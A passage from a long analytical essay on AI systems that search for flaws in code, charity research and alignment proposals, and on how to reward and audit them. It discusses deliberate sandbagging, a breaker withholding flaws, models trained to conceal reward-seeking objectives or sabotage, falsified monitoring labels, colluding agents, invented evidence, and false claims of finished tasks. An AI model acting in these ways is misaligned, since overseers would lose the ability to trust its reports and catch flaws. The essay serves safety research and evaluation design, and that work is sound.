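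Two measures help compare these results: precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall, the share of real flaws that a breaker reports. Precision is easier to measure because it only requires checking the reports. Measuring recall also requires knowing which flaws the breaker missed.

### Programs with known bugs

*FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (Sheng, Kezic and colleagues, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 77 challenges from 43 open-source projects. Each challenge contains at least one previously reported bug. The model gets the source code and a harness, but no description of the bug. It has 100 turns or 30 minutes, whichever runs out first, to write inputs that crash the program.

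The harness runs each input three times and counts a crash only if it happens the same way every time. Two crashes count as one if they involve the same type of fault in the same few functions. Any crash in the code under test earns credit, so a model can succeed without finding the reported bug.

| Model | Challenges with a crash | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60 | $193 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | $253 |
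| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35 | $43 |

Sonnet crashed four programs that Opus didn't, so together the models crashed 64. No model crashed the remaining 13. Opus often stopped early, using a median of 51 turns, despite instructions to search thoroughly. It probably missed extra bugs in the easier programs as a result, since it tended to use its full allowance on the hardest ones.

Nobody knows how many bugs these programs contain, so the 60 out of 77 doesn't measure recall. The benchmark also can't show how a model behaves when there is nothing to find. The harness rejects wrong guesses about code within seconds, but if an AI system looking for flaws in a written argument raises nineteen wrong objections before a right one, somebody has to read all twenty.

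### Findings in real software

The largest set of results with outside checking comes from Anthropic, which uses its models to search open-source software for flaws. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, meaning every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before any triage (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and judged 6,009 valid, or 94.2% (Anthropic, 2026).

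That precision is high, but it was measured on only 17% of the candidates and applies to the rest only if the firms reviewed a typical sample. The models were also less reliable at judging severity than at judging whether a flaw existed. In an earlier count of 1,752 findings that the model Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated.

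Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has questioned the 94.2%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that he counted 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. The 94.2% and Garrity's counts could both be right, since a duplicate can describe a real flaw. Garrity also found only 217 entries marked as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 findings as patched.

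Curl's maintainers, by contrast, accepted only 5 of the 45 findings from Anthropic's scanner as vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that no security firm checks the scanner's findings before they go to maintainers. Maintainers may also have a stricter idea of what counts as a vulnerability, and curl may have few vulnerabilities left that such tools can find. In May, Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) reported that Mythos had found just one.

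AI findings can need a lot of filtering before they become good reports. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the findings became separate reports.

AI can also find flaws that never cause a crash. Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026) describes NOVA, a system from the security group Unit 42 that read the code of 3,915 open-source projects and reported 14,090 vulnerabilities. About 92% were in categories that fuzzers handle badly. For example, a program may check who a user is but not whether that user is allowed to do what they requested. To find this kind of flaw, NOVA has to work out what the program is supposed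 to do.

The evidence for NOVA's total is weaker than the evidence for Anthropic's. NOVA's own validation pipeline confirmed every finding, and Unit 42 hasn't named any of the affected projects, so outsiders can't check the findings. Some findings have better support. In 2,776 cases where an application relied on a flawed package, NOVA launched a working attack from the application itself. Another 85 findings matched flaws in public records, most of them published two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

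### Inferring the missing specification

A fuzzer could help with flaws like these if somebody wrote down what the program should do. In *Code-Augur* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent does this. When the agent decides a piece of code is safe, it has to state the assumption behind that decision as an assertion, a check inside the program that fails if the assumption is false. A fuzzer then tries to make the assertion fail.

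One of their examples is a flaw in Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats:

1. An attacker supplies a colour profile that declares 13 channels per pixel.
2. The library pairs it with a colour space that has one channel. A check should reject the mismatch, but it accepts one wildcard type without comparing the two numbers.
3. The library stores both numbers, and nothing visibly goes wrong.
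4. Later, another part of the library tries to read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer and runs past the end.

An agent that reads the check can easily conclude that the channel counts always match. Code-Augur can turn this conclusion into the assertion "the channel counts are equal". The fuzzer then only has to reach the second step to show that the agent was wrong, whereas an ordinary fuzzer has to reach the fourth.

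A failed assertion doesn't always mean the program has a flaw. The agent may have misunderstood the program and asserted something that doesn't have to be true. In that case, the agent corrects the assertion and the fuzzer runs again.

Luo and colleagues compared Code-Augur with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and with Atlantis, which won a US government contest for automated bug finding. The table shows the results when all three used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first set of programs comes from the contest, and its organisers planted the flaws. The second set contains flaws disclosed between February and April 2026.

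| | Planted flaws found | Other flaws in those programs | Recent flaws found | Other flaws in those programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-Augur | 33 of 39 | 26 | 8 of 24 | 50 |
| Claude Code | 32 of 39 | 12 | 10 of 24 | 26 |
| Atlantis | 25 of 39 | 11 | 9 of 22 | 20 |

Code-Augur found the most flaws, 117 in total, and failed assertions led to 45 of them. But it also cost about $45 per audit, compared with $16 for Claude Code. Its recall on the recent flaws was low. It missed 16 of the 24 known flaws, even though it found 50 others in the same programs. A developer who saw only those 50 might have thought the search was nearly complete.

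Outside these tests, Code-Augur found 22 new vulnerabilities in seven projects, and developers had fixed or confirmed 16 of them when the paper appeared. Because some of the candidates were logic flaws that would not cause a crash, Luo and colleagues read each report, traced the problem through the code and judged whether the behaviour went against the developers' intentions. Code-Augur can write a likely specification, but a person still has to decide whether it is correct.

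An AI breaker could use the first half of this method on an alignment proposal. Whenever it found nothing wrong with a step, it would have to write down why. For the diamond vault, it might accept the step in which reviewers label the training scenes and write, "No training scene contains tampering that the reviewers would miss." This would give the developers a specific claim for someone else to attack, which is more useful than a report that the step looks sound.

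The second half is harder to copy, because a written claim can't be run the way a fuzzer runs a program. The developers could ask another AI model to check the claim, but Luo and colleagues warn that a validator model tends to share the blind spots of the model that made the mistake.

### GiveWell's AI critics

GiveWell's reports are closer to alignment proposals than software is. They argue from studies and assumptions to a conclusion, in this case how much good a health programme does for its cost. Between May and September 2025, GiveWell tested AI critics on six areas of its research. First, a model summarised the academic literature in 15 to 20 pages. A second step gave a model this summary and GiveWell's own material, and told it to:

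1. write 20 to 30 possible criticisms without filtering them
2. check whether the report already dealt with each one
3. estimate how much each could change the programme's cost-effectiveness
4. choose the best 15.

GiveWell's researchers then read the list and picked out the criticisms worth investigating.

| Research area | Criticisms | Worth investigating | Not previously considered by GiveWell |
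|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of malnutrition | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
| Malaria vaccines | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | about 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Seasonal malaria medicine | three separate runs | 3 | 0 |

In the first five areas, 14 of about 85 criticisms were worth investigating, which fits GiveWell's estimate that it set aside about 85% of criticisms. Six of the 14 were new to GiveWell. One of the six was about programmes for malnourished children. Health workers weigh the children when they enter a programme and again when they leave. Children tend to enter at their worst, so some would gain weight without treatment. GiveWell agrees that this probably makes its estimate of the benefit too high.

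The other eight were concerns that GiveWell already had but hadn't included in the documents it gave the model. A commenter on GiveWell's forum post suggested that the model might have read them online during training, but GiveWell replied that it hadn't published them. They are fair evidence that the model could find real concerns independently, though GiveWell doesn't say how many of its other unpublished concerns the model missed.

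Staff spent about 75 minutes on each area, 15 preparing the material and 60 reviewing the results. Across the five areas, that comes to about 27 minutes for each of the 14 criticisms worth investigating. This is little time, but it doesn't include the investigation. GiveWell's researchers judged only whether a concern was plausible and important enough to look into, so some of the 14 may turn out to be wrong.

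These are GiveWell's own estimates from an informal trial. Its staff developed the instructions by trial and error and didn't measure what a researcher could have found by reading the literature for the same 75 minutes. In December 2025, GiveWell put the relevant share at around 30%, based on an impression of newer models' output rather than a second test.

The instructions probably lowered the precision. If a report has three weaknesses worth pursuing, a list of 15 can't have a precision above 20%. GiveWell could have let the model return a shorter list, but it also found that AI was not helpful for filtering the criticisms AI had generated.

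Some of the criticisms combined a reasonable concern with invented evidence. One was that free chlorine dispensers might make local officials less willing to invest in piped water. GiveWell thought this was plausible and plans to investigate it, but the model supported it with focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that apparently never took place. The model also gave figures without a sound basis, such as a 15–25% fall in cost-effectiveness.

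A judge should score the concern and the evidence in such an objection separately. If the judge can only mark the whole objection true or false, they must either dismiss the concern or give the critic credit for false evidence.

### What the test oracle decides

GiveWell's 15% and Anthropic's 94.2% aren't comparable, so they don't show that AI is six times better at finding flaws in code than in arguments. The security firms asked whether a vulnerability was real, while GiveWell asked whether a criticism was likely to affect its conclusions. GiveWell also tested older models with simple instructions.

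A fairer comparison is with curl, whose maintainers also had to decide whether each problem mattered. By that standard, the scanner's precision was about 11%, slightly below GiveWell's 15%.

The lack of a test oracle matters more for deciding whether a problem is real. A curl maintainer can run the program that came with a report and see the bug. To check a suggestion from GiveWell's model that floods make water cloudy and weaken chlorine, the staff had to look for studies on cloudy water, and they still hadn't checked how many of the original trials took place in flood years.

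Letting other AI models do the judging can reduce this work. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem* describes a system, built by Todd, in which separate agents wrote criticisms of GiveWell's work on chlorination, checked their sources, calculated their effect in GiveWell's spreadsheet and argued against them. Of 31 criticisms, 28 survived. Todd reports that none of them contained invented evidence and the whole run cost about $30.

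The separate source check is a sensible response to the invented focus groups, because a model can look for a document much more easily than it can judge an argument. The result of 28 out of 31 is less convincing, because Todd admits that the filters may have been too lenient and GiveWell's staff didn't grade the surviving criticisms. Todd rated seven as critical or moderate. GiveWell replied that its newer system, which also uses several agents, does better than the one it had described, but gave no figures.

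Flaws in alignment proposals would probably be harder for AI to find than flaws in GiveWell's reports. GiveWell found AI most useful on topics with a large literature that its researchers hadn't yet read, such as syphilis. It was less useful for malaria vaccines, which are newer and less studied. A new alignment proposal may have almost no studies behind it, so the breaker would have to rely more on its own reasoning. It would also have to predict how a future model might behave, without being able to look up the answer.

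### Precision against recall

Developers can usually get an AI system to find more flaws by accepting more false reports. When OpenAI trained critic models to find bugs in code in 2024, the settings that caught more bugs also produced more reports of bugs that didn't exist.

Suppose a proposal has 10 real flaws. A cautious breaker submits 5 objections, 4 of them correct, and an eager breaker submits 60, 8 of them correct.

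| | Precision | Recall | Reading time at 4 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious breaker | 80% | 40% | 20 minutes |
| Eager breaker | 13% | 80% | 4 hours |

GiveWell's staff spent roughly four minutes on each criticism. At that rate, a judge would read for 55 minutes for each of the eager breaker's four extra flaws. That time is well spent if one of them is fatal to the proposal, so low precision alone is not a reason to reject an AI breaker. The calculation depends on a judge still recognising a good objection after reading 50 bad ones, and four minutes may be far too short for a difficult argument about training.

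### How to reward an AI critic

Developers who train a model to find flaws have to turn their preferences into a reward. Rewarding every objection teaches the model to make them up, because it can always write another. GiveWell created a mild form of the same pressure when it asked a model for 15 criticisms, although it wasn't training the model.

Rewarding a critic only for objections that a judge accepts creates a different problem, because unsound objections can earn more than honest searching. Suppose the judge accepts 80% of sound objections and 10% of unsound ones, and the critic has a 2% chance of finding a real flaw each time it searches. If an accepted objection earns a reward of 1, an honest search earns 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016 on average. A plausible but unsound objection earns 0.1 on average, about six times as much. Training reinforces whatever earns more, so the critic will gradually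 get better at sounding right. If it learns to get 60% of its unsound objections accepted, each one will earn nearly forty times as much on average as an honest search.

A penalty for rejected objections helps deter unsound ones, much as it raises the reporting threshold in a bug bounty. If the judge accepts a share u of unsound objections, the penalty must exceed u/(1 − u) times the reward for an accepted objection to make unsound ones lose on average. That is 0.11 times the reward when u is 10%, and 1.5 times when u is 60%. Any fixed penalty can therefore become too small if the critic keeps getting more persuasive.

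Audits avoid this weakness. Suppose experts thoroughly check one in ten accepted objections, chosen at random, and the critic loses 20 points for each one they find unsound. When the judge accepts an unsound objection, the critic then keeps its reward of 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 points the tenth time, for an average of 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. A critic that gets more unsound objections accepted by being more persuasive therefore loses more points on average. Human bug hunters might be unable to pay a comparable fine, but an AI critic's penalty is only a number used in training.

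The size of the fine also sets the balance between precision and recall. If the audits are always right, a critic gains on average from an accepted objection only when the probability that the objection is sound exceeds the value in the last column.

| Fine | Average for a sound objection | Average for an unsound one | Submitting pays when the chance of being sound is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | −0.1 | 9% |
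| 20 | 1 | −1.1 | 52% |
| 100 | 1 | −9.1 | 90% |

A developer looking for one fatal flaw should choose something near the first row and accept a lot of reading. The second row would waste less of the judge's time on routine checks of many proposals. The third row would discourage the critic from submitting a serious objection it was only 80% sure of.

Real auditors will make mistakes. With a fine of 20, they have to catch at least 48% of the unsound objections they check, or persuasion becomes worthwhile again. That should be easy for software, where an auditor can run the attack. For a written proposal, an auditor who just reads the objection more slowly may fall for the same argument as the judge. An experiment on a small trained reporter would take more resources, but good writing can't change its result.

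## How can one tell whether a search that found nothing was any good?

An expert can audit the objections an AI critic submits, but if the critic submits none, the proposal may be sound or the critic may be bad at finding flaws. When random tests find no failures, a simple formula gives an upper limit on how often the target fails, but for any other search, somebody has to measure how good the searcher is.

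### Three hundred clean tests

Suppose a system fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. If the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

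Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 patients, but advises readers to check how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. A trial in which nobody tests the patients' livers will probably report no liver damage.

The rule also fails if the tests aren't independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, study software whose failures may come in clusters. If x is the failure rate and λ is the chance that one failure follows another, the chance of n clean tests in their model is

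(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A system that fails 1% of the time passes 300 tests in a row about 5% of the time if its failures are independent. If λ, the correlation between consecutive test results, is 90%, it passes them 73% of the time, because the failures come in bursts with long runs of passes between them.

Developers can also tune a system to pass the test, as *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) notes. A reporter trained on staged thefts might handle 300 more staged thefts perfectly and still miss a real one.

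A breaker's search departs even further from the rule's assumptions, because the breaker chooses each attempt, often based on what happened in the last one. The 1% therefore doesn't describe any fixed population of inputs. *CART* (2026) used fixed test cases as starting points for a search that adapted to the target model. The gap between the fixed cases and the adaptive search was largest where the fixed cases had produced almost no failures. Variants exposed further weaknesses even though the original wording had looked safe.

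Developers cannot use the rule alone to judge whether a written proposal is sound. If a breaker writes 300 objections and a judge correctly rejects them all, the developers can conclude at most that this breaker's next objection is unlikely to be valid. How strongly this suggests the proposal is sound depends on the breaker's recall, which the developers can measure only on flaws they already know about.

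### Planting flaws to measure a search

Gerald Weinberg suggested in 1970 testing programmers with seeded flaws, meaning flaws planted on purpose to see whether a search finds them. He borrowed the idea from SAGE, an American air-defence system whose operators watched radar screens for rare aircraft. The system added artificial aircraft to keep the operators alert, which also let it measure how many they spotted. Harlan Mills of IBM later applied seeding to software.

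Suppose developers plant 20 flaws in a proposal and keep the list secret. A breaker reports 15 of them, or 75%, along with 9 real flaws. If it has also found 75% of the real ones, there are 9/0.75 = 12 real flaws, and 3 remain undiscovered.

Twenty planted flaws give only a rough measurement. At 95% confidence, the breaker's true success rate could be from about 51% to 91%, so there could be 10 to 18 real flaws. The estimate is also too low if the planted flaws are easier to find than the real ones. If the breaker is only half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, there are 24 real flaws and 15 are still unfound.

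Suppose the breaker finds 15 of the 20 planted flaws and no real ones. If the proposal has a fatal flaw that is as hard to find as the planted ones, the breaker had a 75% chance of finding it. Developers who began 90% sure there was a fatal flaw should lower that to 69%, using the same formula as for an unclaimed prize. Even if the breaker finds all 20 planted flaws, by the rule of three it could still miss up to about 15% of such flaws. At that miss rate, the developers should still see a 57% chance of a fatal flaw.

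### How realistic are planted bugs?

Mutation testing plants bugs automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as replacing "and" with "or", and engineers count how many copies fail at least one test. To catch a change, a test has to run the altered code, put the program into a wrong state, and check an output that the wrong state affects. Some changes have no effect on what the program does, so no test can catch them, and finding and excluding them can take a lot of work.

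Mutation testing assumes that competent programmers write programs that are nearly right, so small changes to the code resemble their mistakes. This assumption is less likely to hold for alignment proposals, where the whole approach may rest on a mistake.

Two benchmarks for fuzzers plant bugs in different ways. LAVA (2016) looks for parts of the input that a program reads but hardly uses, then adds code that causes a memory error when those parts hold a particular value. For each bug, it supplies an input that triggers the error, which proves that the bug is real. Magma (2020) puts back bugs that developers had fixed and adds checks that record when a fuzzer reaches or triggers one.

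Artificial bugs appear to be easier to find than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, including some of LAVA's. The programs also contained 50 real bugs from public records, and no fuzzer found any of them. The AI agent Code-Augur also found a much larger share of planted flaws than of recently disclosed ones, though in different programs.

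Magma uses real bugs, which avoids this problem but creates another for AI breakers, because a language model's training data may include descriptions of the bugs and their fixes. Magma's bugs are also all ones that people had already found.

### Auditing games

AI researchers plant flaws in models too. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem, and another team investigates without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting faults in how its work was graded, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective.

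People can play each game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI auditors can start afresh every time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that an AI investigator solved the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick with an early idea, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another Anthropic agent, which held hundreds of conversations at once, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. Anthropic cautions that it also used the Marks game while developing the investigator, and that planted behaviours may not resemble real ones.

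AuditBench has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Each behaviour appears in four models, which differ in how they were trained to show it and how they were trained not to admit it. An investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 examined every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each attempt it named ten suspected behaviours, and the attempt succeeded if any was right.

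| What the average covers | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat, all models | 35.5% |
| The best tool, all models | 58.0% |
| All tools, easiest group of models | 51.3% |
| All tools, hardest group of models | 22.2% |

The best tool used a second model to write varied openings, which the target then continued as plain text. The success rate for finding the same 14 behaviours depended on how they had been planted. It was 51.3% for the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest, which had learned from example conversations and had been penalised for confessing. If a breaker had found 9 real flaws, the first rate would suggest about 18 in total and the second about 41.

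Some investigators had the evidence but still got the answer wrong. One model became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but the investigators mistook it for a habit of flattering the user.

Evidence can also get lost in a summary. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher given two hours to review the results classified all five models correctly. The auditor's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage.

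A developer who receives a clean summary from an AI breaker should therefore read the most suspicious entries in the breaker's log. This test was easy, though, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

### Planting a flaw in a written proposal

Developers could run a similar game with text:

1. An editor makes several versions of a proposal, plants one flaw in each, and leaves a few versions sound at that point.
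2. A second person checks that each planted flaw really breaks the argument. Deleting a redundant sentence would be like a mutation that doesn't change what a program does.
3. The editor rewords the same passages in every version, so that a change of style doesn't give the flaw away.
4. The breaker reviews each version in a separate session.
5. A judge compares its reports with the secret list, and counts how often it reports a planted flaw that isn't there.

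The table gives three examples for the proposal in which a trusted operator stages scenes in the diamond vault.

| Difficulty | Planted change | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | The reward uses the reviewers' labels instead of the operator's | The plain human simulator gets full marks again |
| Medium | The text drops a rule that hides from the reporter whether an operator staged the scene | The reporter can learn to tell the truth only when an operator is involved |
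| Hard | The assistants who check the operator's labels now see only the reviewers' video | A mistaken label can pass the check whenever the video looks normal |

Planting flaws of varying difficulty makes the result more informative. Suppose the breaker again finds 15 of 20 planted flaws, made up of all 7 easy ones, 6 of 7 medium ones and 2 of 6 hard ones. The proposal's writers have probably removed the easy flaws already, so the real flaws may be more like the hard group. If the breaker finds only a third of the real flaws, the 9 it found suggest a total of 27 rather than 12.

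An editor can plant only flaws that somebody has thought of. Developers could also test the breaker on old proposals that looked sound until someone published an unexpected counterexample. The breaker's training data would have to end before the counterexample appeared.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, suggest a related test of human researchers for future research. One team would prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers. Another team, also using AI agents, would try to catch them, and the experimenters would record which errors were missed. If experienced people missed simple planted errors, their failure to find subtle ones would be weak evidence that there were none. There are no results yet.

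### A breaker that keeps its findings back

An AI breaker might withhold a flaw it has found, as a bug bounty hunter might while waiting for a larger prize. The AI might do this because the flawed proposal would serve a goal it has, or because its training taught it to hold back. Researchers call deliberate underperformance in an evaluation "sandbagging".

Planted flaws help only if the breaker can't tell them from real ones. Suppose it can, and it reports 18 of 20 planted flaws but only the 3 least serious of the 9 real flaws it knows about. Because it reported 90% of the planted flaws, the developers estimate that there are 3/0.9, or about 3.3, real flaws. They conclude that the search is nearly complete, even though the breaker has withheld six real flaws.

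*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well auditors can detect deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify those two. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one underperformer and accusing all three harmless models. The first team had given the harmless models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, which made them look suspicious.

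The auditors then had another 80 hours and permission to train the models. They caught the underperformer they had missed, but still classified only two of the five correctly.

The training worked better than the detection. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored every underperforming model to full performance. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Demonstrations of other tasks, on which the models had not underperformed, didn't work.

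For a breaker, this suggests training on a worked example of someone finding a serious flaw in an alignment proposal. If the breaker then reports more real flaws, the developers benefit whether or not it had been hiding them. Training on software bugs might not have the same effect. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that underperform for their own reasons.

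Because the researchers trained this behaviour in, the game doesn't show how often models underperform without such training. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which advanced models recognised that they were being tested and imitated weaker systems. They think basic monitoring would probably catch current models. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* has since announced case studies from summer 2026 in which models from several developers falsified labels used for monitoring AI. That is uncomfortably close to a breaker or judge giving a false verdict, but a few case studies can't show how common it is.

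### Errors that nobody is hiding

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a search can mislead everyone even if the AI systems are not trying to sabotage it. They consider a plan in which AI agents research the safety of the next generation of agents. People or agents then combine the results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be free of hidden objectives.

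The argument starts with tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge in systematically flawed ways. One such task is deciding what an experiment on a small, safe model shows about a dangerous one. When people train agents by approving their answers, the agents learn to satisfy the reviewers, and an AI critic can learn this too. The remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that reviewers don't notice.

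Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents can produce more research than people have time to read, and later agents may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

Combining the results as if they were independent can introduce another error. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if they share an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all ten are wrong if it is false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. The same applies to ten clean reports from breakers that share an assumption.

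Most sciences eventually correct such errors. Physicists gave up the idea that light travels through an "aether" after experiments and a better theory counted against it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on this, because a mistaken assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone notices.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Joe Carlsmith is more optimistic about part of the work. He argues that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. This seems right for an experiment on a small reporter, which another laboratory can repeat. His argument is less reassuring about the step from the small reporter to a much more capable one, where Bowkis and colleagues expect trouble.

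Their case is mainly an argument, and they don't measure how many errors get past reviewers. They cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, but acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. Their proposed test with hidden errors would help show how serious the problem is.

### Rivals and copies

Security teams reduce the risk of a missed or withheld flaw by letting rivals search the same system. A bounty hunter who keeps a flaw secret may lose the reward to someone else. This works for AI breakers only if they differ enough from one another. Copies of one model share blind spots, which makes a two-breaker estimate misleading, and if one copy withholds a flaw, another may well do the same.

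Giving copies of an investigator different tools can make their searches less alike. In AuditBench, the investigator sometimes received transcripts from Petri, an automated tool that tests models in many scenarios. It detected a habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 17 with chat alone. But it detected a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 attempts with the transcripts, compared with 60 with chat alone, so running both searches would cover more than repeating either one.

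Developers can also reward breakers for finding flaws that others miss, for example by dividing one point per flaw among everyone who reports it. If ten breakers report the human simulator, each gets a tenth of a point, while a breaker that finds something new gets a full point. This discourages withholding as long as some rival might report the flaw. It doesn't work if every rival is a copy that will also keep quiet. Developers must also prevent the breakers from communicating, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack used a shared message board to recruit one another.

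Developers can use planted flaws to measure how much extra copies of a model help. Suppose one copy misses 25% of the planted flaws. Five independent searchers with the same miss rate would all miss a given flaw about once in a thousand times, while five copies that always behaved identically would all miss it 25% of the time. Developers can run five copies and count the flaws that all of them miss. If all five miss the same four of 20 planted flaws, a sixth copy probably won't find them either, and the money would be better spent on a different model or a person.

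## Is alignment enough like security for these methods to carry over?

Developers who set a scope, pay for valid reports or plant flaws treat an alignment proposal much like a security system. AI safety researchers disagree about whether the comparison holds. In security, one strange failure can be a serious finding because somebody may learn to trigger it on purpose, whereas in many other kinds of engineering a method that works 99% of the time is a good start.

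### Yudkowsky's two dialogues

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argued for the comparison between alignment and security in two fictional conversations between a security professional and a philanthropist. The first, *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), starts from the weakness of random testing that the secret eight-byte value illustrated. Random testing may never produce an input that makes a program misbehave, but an attacker who understands the program might work one out.

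The attacker needn't be a person. Yudkowsky argues that any process that selects strongly for particular outcomes, which he calls optimisation, can push a system into states its designers never imagined. The second dialogue, his *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), extends this to any complex system under such pressure, whether from outside or from within.

He also distinguishes "ordinary paranoia", which means imagining attacks and blocking them, from the rarer skill of looking for assumptions in the argument for safety and removing them. For example, a paranoid programmer might encrypt the file of users' passwords and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. Using seven hidden keys would add little, because an attacker who can find two of them can probably find the rest. A better design stores only a one-way hash of each password, which is a scrambled value. The computer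 can check a password against the hash but can't easily recover the password from it, so the system depends much less on keeping the file secret.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI, arguing that developers shouldn't build a system that searches for something harmful and then rely on clever defences to make the search fail. The AI in the diamond vault runs such a search, because some of the plans that please its reviewers are thefts, and adding more cameras is a defence of the same kind as adding more keys.

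His argument has two main premises. Something in the AI's training or planning must favour the flawed cases, and a failure must be too harmful to tolerate. A commenter on the second dialogue challenged the second premise for ordinary software. Banks lose some money to fraud every year, but much stricter security might cost them more than it saved. This is a good reply when a bank can refund the loss, but not when the loss is permanent.

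### A security tester's lessons

The LessWrong user elspood, a tester with more than 20 years' experience, supports the comparison from practice. *Security Mindset* (elspood, 2022) argues that a system will have any failure its designers didn't plan against, though they may be lucky enough not to trigger it. elspood used to ask programmers to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature. For an online shop, programmers might consider what happens if someone orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, tries to pay −$100 or types program code into the order details.

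elspood tested one organisation every year and kept finding the same flaw, which let an attacker's text run as a program in another user's browser. Each time, the organisation added a filter for the latest attack. The lasting repair was to encode all such text on output so that browsers would display it and never run it. According to elspood, the software industry needed many examples before it understood this, and alignment researchers may not get many real failures to learn from.

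Some of the discussion below the essay, in *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, weakens the lesson. One commenter pointed out that a few people had known the correct fix from the start. elspood replied that defining the fix precisely still took time, and that knowledge of it spread slowly even among security specialists. They also called alignment an "oblique or orthogonal problem" to software security in many ways, and could imagine researchers solving alignment first.

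A commenter in the same discussion suggested why few people work as breakers. Someone who solves alignment would become famous, so builders have a reason to overlook weak points in their own ideas. A breaker who refutes a proposal annoys its author and gains little credit, because everyone expects most proposals to fail. The commenter had offered $1,000 to anyone who changed the commenter's mind, and nobody had taken up the offer. This is weak evidence, because the offer appeared only on a profile page and elspood hadn't seen it.

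elspood replied that security has solved part of this problem with public rankings of bounty hunters and communities that admire good attacks. Yudkowsky himself also gained status by breaking other people's proposals. elspood thought a bounty with a leaderboard might attract breakers where one person's private offer had not, but warned that people could mistake breakers running out of ideas for a victory by the builders.

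Developers also need to recognise who is good at breaking systems. In the second dialogue, Yudkowsky claims that people who lack the deeper security skill can't tell who has it. A commenter gave a partial counterexample from a medical-equipment company. The company put one of its own developers in charge of security, paid for training and conferences, and let him hire consultants. After some years he could judge the consultants' work.

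### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, rejects the comparison. Pope (2023), in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, starts from the premise that most fields aren't like security, so anyone who borrows its intuitions has to show that they fit machine learning. He then lists ways in which they don't:
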